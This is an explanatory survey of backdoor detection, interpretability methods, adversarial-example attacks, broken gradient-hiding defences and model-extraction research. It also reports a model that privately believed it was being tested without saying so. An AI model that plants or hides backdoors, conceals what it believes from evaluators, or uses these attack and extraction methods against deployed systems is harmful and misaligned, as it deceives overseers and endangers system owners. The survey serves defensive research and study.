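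Neuron order has a large effect even in small networks. On five-layer networks that recognise handwritten digits, all trained from scratch with no common starting point, the linear classifier detected backdoors barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54. Sorting each layer's weights by size, which removes the effect of neuron order, raised the AUC to 0.87. For networks that recognise traffic signs, sorting raised it from 0.44 to 0.90. In round 11, where the networks typically started from pre-trained ones, sorting lowered the AUC for all three architectures, in one case from 1.00 to 0.80, because it discarded useful information about position.

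Clean fine-tunes of the base model help show what ordinary training changes. They don't have to be trained on the suspect model's task, since Khilar recovered triggers using clean models trained on an unrelated one. The training recipe matters more than the task. When Khilar used the highest z-score to decide whether a model had a backdoor, the detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoor in that test.

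The most helpful model to compare a suspect fine-tune with is a clean version of the same fine-tune. In an earlier experiment that Bulut describes, a language model with access to the weights was given 17 pairs of fine-tunes, each with one backdoored and one clean model, and picked the backdoored one every time. When it examined each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. Auditors rarely have a matching clean version, but anyone with the base model, suitable data and enough computing power can make ordinary clean fine-tunes.

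All of this depends on the base model being clean. If the base already contains the backdoor, both copies have it, and the subtraction removes it along with everything else they share.

### Without a base model

An auditor with no base model can still compare a suspect network with a large collection of others. In the TrojAI table, the classifier that skipped subtraction reached 0.89 or more in five of the six rounds, after training on more than a hundred networks per round that were already labelled clean or backdoored. According to Khilar, the adapter detector that achieved perfect separation needed 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model. Such collections are practical for a public library that checks many similar models, but much less so for someone with one unusual model. They also have to include backdoors similar enough to the one in question.

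The auditor can also run the model, as the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues does. Lelle tried a simple version, putting various phrases in front of prompts and checking whether any changed the answers. It worked on the 7-billion-parameter model with the threshold set on the smaller one, but the phrases have to resemble the trigger. When the trigger was changed to "system override authorized by admin token A7X" and the test set had no similar phrase, the method's main statistic did not separate backdoored adapters from clean ones.

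If the seller built the entire network, there may be no base model to ask for, and cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of network, inspecting the weights alone need not reveal a backdoor. Bulut also describes an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which two language models audited single models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. They could both inspect the weights and run the models. Of the audited models, 114 had backdoors planted by editing a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 per cent of these and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 per cent. Astra wrongly flagged one of the 103 unedited models and Claude wrongly flagged two, but Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 instead of identifying them as clean.

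## Studies of ordinary trained networks and the features they use

Most networks have no deliberately planted behaviour, so an investigator has no known trigger to look for and no correct answer to check results against. Investigators usually try to work out which features the network represents internally.

### Why single weights are hard to read

In a ReLU network, the size of one weight means little by itself. The second neuron of the four-input network from the first section computes ReLU(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2), and the score subtracts four times its output. Multiplying everything in the brackets by 10 gives ReLU(10x₂ + 10x₃ + 10x₄ − 20), which is always ten times as large. If the score then subtracts 0.4 times this output, every answer stays the same, even though the neuron's input weights are ten times as large and its output weight is a tenth as large. Neurons can also swap places without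 changing the function, as the previous section explained. In the slides *Understanding neural networks from their weights*, Dooms concludes that the weights in ordinary networks "are not meaningful".

A neuron can also respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe one in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", which appears in the names of both the tool (John the Ripper) and the Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention John.

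### Three features in two dimensions

For years, the leading explanation for such neurons was superposition: a network that has more features than neurons stores the features as overlapping directions. The simplest example has two neurons and three features, each stored as a pair of numbers:

a = (1, 0)
b = (−1/2, √3/2)
c = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Drawn as arrows, these pairs of numbers have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. To read how active a feature is, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the feature's number for that neuron and adds the two results. When only a is active, reading a gives 1, and reading b gives 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −1/2, although b is absent. Every pair interferes by the same amount. For b and c, the sum is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2.

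| Active features | Activity of the two neurons | Readings of a, b, c | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a and b | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

ReLU removes the interference when only one feature is active, so this way of storing features works well when they rarely occur together. When two are active, the network outputs each at half strength, and when all three are active, its output is the same as when none are. The first neuron's activation rises with a and falls with b and c, so it is hard to interpret on its own.

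### Turning activity into named features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this overlap. It takes the list of numbers x that a layer produces, converts it into a much longer list f that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(Ex + e)
rebuilt x = Df

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants e to make the rebuilt list accurate while keeping few entries of f active. In the small example, the columns of D should end up as a, b and c. Researchers then read the texts that activate each entry most strongly and name the entry, for example "snow" or "refusal".

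To measure how much the features leave out, researchers can put the rebuilt numbers back into the model and test how well it still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at one layer usually made a language model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, cite a similar published figure for GPT-4. Rebuilding one layer with an autoencoder of 16 million features left the model at the level it had reached after 10 per cent of its training. The features seem to miss much of what a large model learns late in training.

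Circuit tracing connects features across layers. Researchers replace a layer with a transcoder, which is trained to predict the layer's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. For a given prompt, they can then graph how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Finding the smallest circuit is intractable in general, so these graphs come from approximate methods.

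Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) traces how one influential input affects a model, in work that Anthropic presents as preliminary. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about the level of guessing. They found that features for harm interacted with a feature for refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. The refusal feature therefore explains most of the sentence's effect, but the researchers didn't need the features to find the sentence, because they had written it themselves.

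Names can also make features look more precise than they are. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection. It also reports that different teams mapping the same model got different results. This may be partly because the same content can be divided into features in different ways. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), which tests a related kind of autoencoder, found that individual features differed but together covered a stable region of the input space.

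### A return to single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons had been readable all along. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion parameters. Most of its neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron they studied does. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. New text written from the descriptions could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions can therefore help find untried inputs that strongly influence a neuron, although these inputs may not affect the model's answer.

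Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent concepts related to the fact.

Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata, who helped find it, now says that no later part of the network uses that combination. Improving the classifier's architecture, without changing its size or training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. Versions across a 300-fold range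 of sizes were also largely interpretable, and the smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. If the Qwen3-32B estimate holds up, a network's size isn't what makes its features unclear. But Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

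Weak neuron activations may matter more than a small rise in loss, a measure of prediction error, suggests. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations on each run, the loss rose by 2.9 per cent, which they consider modest. In the much smaller model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a 4.8 per cent rise was enough to undo nearly three-quarters of the training. The two models may not be comparable, but a rise of a few per cent can mean that a model has lost much of what it learned.

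*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to this work, points out that one original aim of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Average loss is a poor guide to such behaviour, because a neuron that matters in one passage out of a million could disappear without visibly changing the average, and a backdoor could depend on such a neuron.

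### Layers designed to be readable

Another approach is to build networks whose weights are easier to interpret. A bilinear layer has no ReLU. Each of its neurons computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them together:

output = (w · x)(v · x)

The output is therefore a sum of products of two inputs, and the weights give the exact strength of each product. Linear algebra can rewrite this sum as a set of separate patterns, each with a strength λ:

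output = λ₁(p₁ · x)² + λ₂(p₂ · x)² + …

For example, x₁ AND x₂ is the product x₁x₂, which equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². With only x₁ on, the two terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. With both on, they are 1 and 0.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found nearly the same structure in a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. The structure reverses the sentiment of the next word after a negation such as "not". A sentiment feature alone activates a positive pattern (strength 0.62) and a negative one (strength −0.66) about equally, so they cancel, but adding a negation feature strongly activates the positive pattern. Pearce and colleagues say they chose this example because it was clear.

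Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle with a known answer, in which a classifier's labels depend on how closely a picture matches a secret image of the digit 1. Earlier investigators had needed several methods, the original data and a hint to solve it. Pearce and colleagues couldn't analyse the original network, but when they trained a bilinear network on the same task, its weights contained one dominant pattern that matched the secret image.

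The method also showed that classifiers of handwritten digits, which Pearce and colleagues trained without any safeguard against overfitting, relied partly on stray pixels near the edge of the picture. These pixels are active in fewer than 1 per cent of the images. Using only the weights, they designed a faint pattern for the edge pixels that, when added to an image, made the classifier mistake other digits for a chosen one. When they added random noise to the training images, the classifiers learned patterns that looked more like digits. Accuracy is a poor way to notice such problems. Dooms makes a similar point about unexpected patterns, using two models with accuracies of 98.1 and 98.2 per cent.

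Here someone with the weights found influential inputs that ordinary test images would probably never have revealed. But the network was small, and its outputs were ten digits whose meanings were already known. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues needed a sparse autoencoder to get meaningful outputs to explain. They tested language models with up to 16 layers. For most features, two patterns were enough to approximate the feature fairly well when it was active.

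Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers matched a standard design when given equal training time and did slightly worse when given equal data. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) reports that whole language models built from bilinear parts perform about as well as standard ones. But the method is still little used. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts it among only three substantive uses of this kind of mathematics for interpretability.

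Stacking bilinear layers also makes them harder to interpret as a whole. Each layer doubles the number of inputs that can be multiplied together, so ten layers allow products of 1,024 inputs. A product computes AND and 1 − x computes NOT, so a stack of bilinear layers can encode the same logic puzzles as a ReLU network. Telling whether an input ever matters is therefore as hard as it is for a ReLU network, even if each layer is perfectly readable on its own.

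### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary networks, without redesigning them. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the layer's input, v, and adds one pattern, u, to its output. A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so Bushnaq and colleagues search for a split in which each input needs only a few parts. The remaining parts should be safe to switch off, fully or partly, in any combination. For example, if one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, even though the network uses both. During training, an opposing procedure therefore searches for the combination that does the most damage.

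They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The result had about 10,000 working parts, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many had recognizable roles, and they changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing one part by hand. The next table shows how well the model predicted text under different conditions. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

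| Parts in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts weakened by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

So the parts add up to nearly the whole model, but the short list for any one input leaves out a good deal. When the opposing procedure searched for longer than in training, it also found combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal wrecked the output. Some of this could be a side effect of superposition. Idle circuits each add a little noise, which normally cancels out, but removing only the negative noise can make the rest add up. Bushnaq and colleagues don't yet know how well a good explanation needs to withstand such tampering.

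The method also takes a lot of compute. The helper network that predicts which parts matter has roughly 500 million weights, judging by the dimensions in the paper, several times as many as the model it helps explain. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, have since demonstrated a related method on Qwen-3-8B, which has over a hundred times as many weights as that model. Their method links each part to the features it reads or writes, which narrows down the possible ways to split the network.

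### Tokens that training hardly touched

Glitch tokens are the clearest example of influential inputs that researchers have found by examining the weights of ordinary language models. These tokens make a model produce erratic or incoherent text. They are in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever occurred in its training text, so the model never learned how to process them.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain how to use embeddings, the lists of weights that represent each token at the model's input and output, to find tokens that rarely or never appeared in training. Many training procedures shrink all weights slightly at every step, and only examples containing a token push its input weights back up. If each step shrank the weights by one part in 10,000, those of a token that never appeared would fall to less than a ten-thousandth of their original size after 100,000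 steps. Unusually small input weights are therefore a warning sign.

Training adjusts every token's output weights at every step, even for tokens that are never the right answer. The model learns to give all of those tokens very low scores, so their output weights come to point in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the output weights of some tokens known to be unused, then look for other tokens whose weights are close to that average.

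Later methods look for other signs. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes two of them. GlitchHunter looks for dense clusters of unusual embeddings, and its makers studied 182,517 tokens across seven models. GlitchMiner uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model's next word very uncertain. *GlitchProber* (2024) trains a classifier on the model's internal activity for a sample of tokens, then uses it to screen the rest. This took 40 per cent less time than earlier methods and was more accurate.

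*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* looks for words that were too common in training by listing the words associated with the main directions in the output weights, without running the model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some of the strongest directions corresponded to groups of ethically concerning words. This is a clue to what the model was trained on, but it doesn't show which prompts would make the model produce those words.

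Glitch tokens are easy to find for reasons that don't apply to most influential inputs. Each token has its own weights, so an auditor can compare tokens without understanding the rest of the network. An auditor can also test every token, since a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 50,000 runs however large the model is. A rare combination of common tokens has no weights of its own, and there are too many combinations to test them all.

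### Translating activity into text

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing goal of fully understanding how networks work, and now favours research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

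*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of these translation tools, which consists of two copies of the language model. One is trained to describe a list of internal numbers in words, and the other is trained to rebuild the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the numbers, but training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or clear.

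Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. Such checks can confirm a belief that the tool reports, but they can't show how many beliefs it misses, because nobody has a complete list of the model's beliefs.

In every study of an ordinary network, nobody can say how many of the unexplained neurons matter, or to which inputs. If 2 per cent of the neurons in a model with a million neurons remain unexplained, that is 20,000 neurons, and Zeng and colleagues planted backdoors by editing only a few. To measure whether their tool helps an auditor find hidden behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to use a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. On that model, AI agents equipped with the tool did better than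 the alternatives, even without seeing the model's training data.

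## Attacks, secrecy and how much protection opacity gives

An attacker can make an image classifier fail by finding one altered image that gets the wrong label. Following the gradient usually leads to one quickly, so the attacker can skip most of the work that auditors find hard, such as learning what the neurons represent or which pixels matter on average. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example when the change is too small for people to notice or care about.

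### Many small changes

The simplest image classifier, like the perceptrons in the theorems, adds up weighted inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out what happens if an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by a small amount ε, and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the changes push the score in the same direction, so with n values and an average weight size of m:

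change in score = ε × m × n

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the average weight size is 0.01 and the attacker changes each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The score then moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, that is enough to raise its confidence in a label from 5 to 95 per cent.

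Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and a coin flip decides the direction of each change, the score typically moves by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. A tester who added only random noise would conclude that the classifier was very stable.

A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the same step and average weight would change its score by only 0.12. More inputs therefore make the attack easier, unless the weights shrink to compensate. Researchers have suspected a link between vulnerability and the number of inputs since they first identified adversarial examples, according to *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023). Each pixel has a small effect of its own, unlike the parts of an exact trigger, so the attacker can add up these effects instead of searching for a combination.

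The problem remains even when anyone can read the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of this simple kind to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It has one weight per pixel, and the weights can be printed as a picture. Changing every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent, although people could still read the digits. The pattern of changes didn't look related to 3s and 7s.

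For a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient in place of the weights:

change to each pixel = ε × sign(gradient of the error at that pixel)

With one gradient per image, this made a multilayer digit classifier wrong 89 per cent of the time. But deep networks aren't linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they are less linear in the attacker's direction than in random ones. So the sum above explains how tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that another kind of adversarial example, in which the attacker changes only a few inputs, is a natural result of dividing a very high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions.

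Because the gradient changes as the input changes, attackers take many small steps and recompute it after each one. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists results on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, for attacks that may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. An ordinary network that labels 94.78 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly gets 0.0 per cent right under attack.

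### Defences that hid the gradient

Since these attacks depend on the gradient, many defenders tried to make it useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were supposed to work even against an attacker who had the weights, though none came with a proof. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

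Some of the defences put an operation with no useful gradient in front of the network. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest of 16 brightness levels. The output changes in jumps and is flat in between, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But the rounded picture is nearly the same as the original, so the attacker can run the defence normally on the forward pass and then, on the backward pass, treat the rounding as if it did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps of the attack.

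Other defences altered the picture or the network at random, so the gradient was different each time. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. Still other defences first sent the picture through a long repeated computation, which made the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Athalye and colleagues attacked these by searching directly among pictures that the computation would leave unchanged.

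Four of the seven defences, taken alone, ended up with 0 per cent accuracy, and the others with 5, 9 and 55 per cent. One of the two defences that didn't hide gradients kept 47 per cent accuracy. It used adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to label them correctly.

Attack results often reveal a hidden gradient. An attacker who has the weights should do at least as well as one who can only send queries, so if queries work better, the gradient is probably misleading. Another sign is that allowing larger changes to the input doesn't help the attacker. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs and warned that they might not cover every case. Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of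 Security*, argue that passing it is not conclusive.

These defences were a deliberate form of opacity. They disrupted only one way of finding the influential pixels, which remained just as influential.

### What later evaluations found

After 2018, defenders began testing their work against attacks designed for it, but the tests were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past every one of the thirteen published defences they tested, nearly all of which had been through such tests. The researchers needed only existing techniques, and in many cases they simplified the attack or chose a better measure of how close it was to succeeding.

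One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to a picture then make the output change abruptly, which leaves no usable gradient. On RobustBench, a version of this defence is 18.5 per cent accurate under the standard set of attacks. Its accuracy falls to 7.4 per cent under a more persistent evaluation that includes repeated runs of Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients.

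Breaking a defence doesn't take long. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) documents an attack that took two and a half hours from the first look at the code, which it describes as typical. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein ran a standard set of four attacks on more than 50 defended models and found that most were over 10 percentage points less robust than claimed.

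Tramèr and colleagues believed people would always have to tailor the attack to the defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this instead. The best combination of agents broke 37 per cent of defences in the researchers' original code and 87 per cent of versions simplified for teaching. The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so agents using current models may well do better.

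Adversarial training has held up best, because it changes how the network responds to pixels instead of hiding the response. In a copy of RobustBench from April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.68 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 73.71 per cent under attack. The second-place network initially scored higher under attack, at 75.28 per cent, but an attack that worked around a gradient-blocking step reduced that to 73.10.

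Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with undefended ones. Where an exact match for the architecture was available, the robust networks were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on such pictures, depending on the dataset and the type of attack they were built to resist. *Position* (2025) argues that the corresponding problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers.

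### Attacks without the weights

Keeping the weights secret hides the gradient from attackers more thoroughly than rounding does. One of the two main ways around this is a transfer attack, in which attackers train or download a substitute network for the same task, make an adversarial example for it, and send that to the target. This works because networks trained separately often make the same mistakes. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, found that alterations made with public image models also worked reliably on commercial systems whose weights and architectures the researchers didn't know.

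Attackers can also estimate the gradient from queries. If the four-input network from the first section accepts fractional inputs, its score at 1100 is 3. Raising x₁ by 0.01 gives 3.03, raising x₂ by 0.01 gives 3.01, and raising x₃ or x₄ by 0.01 doesn't change the score. Dividing each change in score by 0.01 gives (3, 1, 0, 0), the same gradient that the backward pass computes from the weights. For a photograph, this method takes over 150,000 queries per step, so attackers usually change many pixels at once and keep the changes that help. An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench* notes that searches without gradients are often enough to break a defence, though attacks that use the weights often do better.

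A service can defend itself by distorting the scores it returns. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that adds a consistent bias, so that gradients estimated from the scores point the wrong way. Unlike random noise, this bias doesn't average out over many queries. Under the more successful of two adaptive attacks, the defence held up better than two earlier ones. It has no effect on transfer attacks, which don't use the target's scores.

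### Copying the network

With enough queries, an attacker may be able to work out a network's weights, which is called model extraction. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) traces the problem to a 1991 paper by Baum. The attacker aims to build an equivalent network, which gives the same output as the original for every input, even if its neurons are in a different order.

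Extraction attacks use the point at which a ReLU neuron switches on. In the four-input network, an attacker can set every input to zero and slowly raise x₁. The score stays at zero until x₁ reaches 1/3, then starts to rise. The gradient is (0, 0, 0, 0) just before this bend and (3, 1, 0, 0) just after it. The difference gives the first neuron's input weights, and the bend's location gives the neuron's constant, −1, since 3 × 1/3 − 1 = 0. An attacker who also finds a bend for the second neuron can reconstruct the whole network without understanding what it does.

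Deeper networks are harder to copy, because an attacker sees the later neurons only through the earlier ones. Large language models are harder still. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that these models take tokens, which an attacker can't change by small amounts, and contain components existing methods can't handle. These models are also far larger than any network researchers had extracted, and return their outputs with limited precision.

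Carlini and colleagues therefore attacked only the last layer, which turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose there were two internal numbers and five tokens. Every list of five scores would then be a mixture of the same two lists, so once an attacker had seen two answers that weren't multiples of each other, any third would be a combination of them. With a real model, the attacker collects answers until every new one is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent answers is the model's width, and together they determine the layer's weights, apart from a mixing of the internal numbers that leaves the scores unchanged.

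No commercial service returned the full list of token scores, but some let users raise the scores of chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the top few, which was enough to reconstruct the list. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that the same attack would cost about $2,000 on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and $8,000 on another, but didn't carry it out. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

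The result proves that ordinary answers can reveal secret weights, but the attack recovered only one layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more, and no immediate practical use for that layer. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) continues the theoretical work with simplified models of language.

Extraction research has moved faster for small networks, especially image classifiers. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) deals with networks that return only a label, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with attackers who don't know the architecture. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) breaks a training method that Kurian and Aysu presented as the first defence against this kind of extraction.

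*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that the efficient query methods still need very precise arithmetic, typically 64 bits per number, and work only on relatively small or simple ReLU networks. They don't apply to the larger image networks in that paper, which use 16 bits. An attacker close to the hardware may get further. Coqueret and colleagues used a chip's electromagnetic emissions to tell which neurons were on.

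Size and complexity do protect a network's weights. If a lender's secret formula had five weights and a constant, and the service returned exact scores, an attacker could recover the formula with six well-chosen queries. Nobody has shown how to copy a large commercial network that way, but an attacker who only wants a wrong label doesn't need a copy.

### How much secrecy is worth

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue for keeping some things secret, including whether a model is defended. They ran nine transfer attacks, which are developed on a substitute model, against 181 image classifiers, some of them defended. The attacks generally worked better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, one attack made defended networks mislabel 16 per cent of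 pictures when the substitute was undefended and 29 per cent when it was defended. Earlier studies had used only undefended substitutes, so they underestimated the danger to defended networks.

An attacker would therefore like to know whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to work out what that knowledge is worth. These are the percentages of pictures that targets mislabelled under the same attack on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories:

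| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended substitute | 34.8 | 36.4 |

If the owner announces that the network is defended, the attacker picks a defended substitute and causes errors on 36.4 per cent of pictures. If the owner instead says nothing and randomly uses an undefended network 21.5 per cent of the time, the attacker causes errors on 36.1 per cent of pictures, whether the substitute is defended or undefended. That is about 0.3 percentage points lower than with the announcement.

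Across both datasets and all nine attacks, disclosure hurt the owner in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure hurt the owner by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did no harm on CIFAR-10. These effects are small. Defending the network at all cuts the attacker's best result in the table by nearly 22 points, so having a defence matters far more than keeping it secret.

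Fenaux and colleagues see the result as a sign of a wider conflict, since the attacker in their study learned only one fact about the target. Revealing the weights helps an attacker much more. The next table gives the percentage of pictures mislabelled under their strongest transfer attacks and under attacks that use the weights, with results from RobustBench for the undefended network and from Bunzel for the defended ones.

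| Networks | No attack | Best transfer attack | Attack using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6 | 98 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12 | 29 | 47 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28 | 36 | 53 |

The columns cover overlapping but different sets of networks, so the gaps are only approximate. Keeping the weights secret seems to lower attack success by about 17 points for defended networks, but makes almost no difference for undefended networks on CIFAR-10. It may help more on ImageNet, where the best transfer attack on undefended networks reached 71 per cent. Secrecy seems to work best as an addition to a real defence, as most engineers say of obscurity in general.

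When weights are secret, attackers also have to go through the owner's service. Fenaux and colleagues argue that rate limits can stop most query attacks, which leaves transfer attacks as the most realistic threat, because they may need only one submission. But Carlini and colleagues, who copied the last layer of OpenAI's models, note that enforcing some limits requires a service to track everyone's queries, which is a privacy risk, and that an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. Owners can also watch for suspicious patterns of queries, though other researchers have often found ways past such detectors.

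All of this protection comes from controlling access to the network, and it would work just as well if the owner understood every neuron. It ends if the weights leak, and the owner can't replace them as easily as a cryptographic key.

### One working input, or assurance about all of them

Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. An auditor who wants to certify a network has the defender's task. The theorems on satisfiability expressed this difference mathematically.

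A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and if an attacker may move each by up to eight steps in either direction, there are up to 17^3072 altered versions, or about 10^3780. An auditor would have to rule out all of them, while the attacker needs only one that works. An auditor who tries an attack that fails learns only that this particular search didn't find one, which is why reported robustness has often fallen when someone searched harder.

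For some networks, it is possible to prove that no small change to a given picture will make the network mislabel it. RobustBench includes a small network for which a verification method guarantees that 32.24 per cent of the test pictures keep their correct label under every allowed change. The best known attack leaves 32.64 per cent correct, so the proof misses at most 0.4 per cent of the test pictures. But the network labels only 44.73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, less than half the figure for the leading network without such a guarantee. The guarantee also covers only small changes to those test pictures, not a sticker or a planted trigger.

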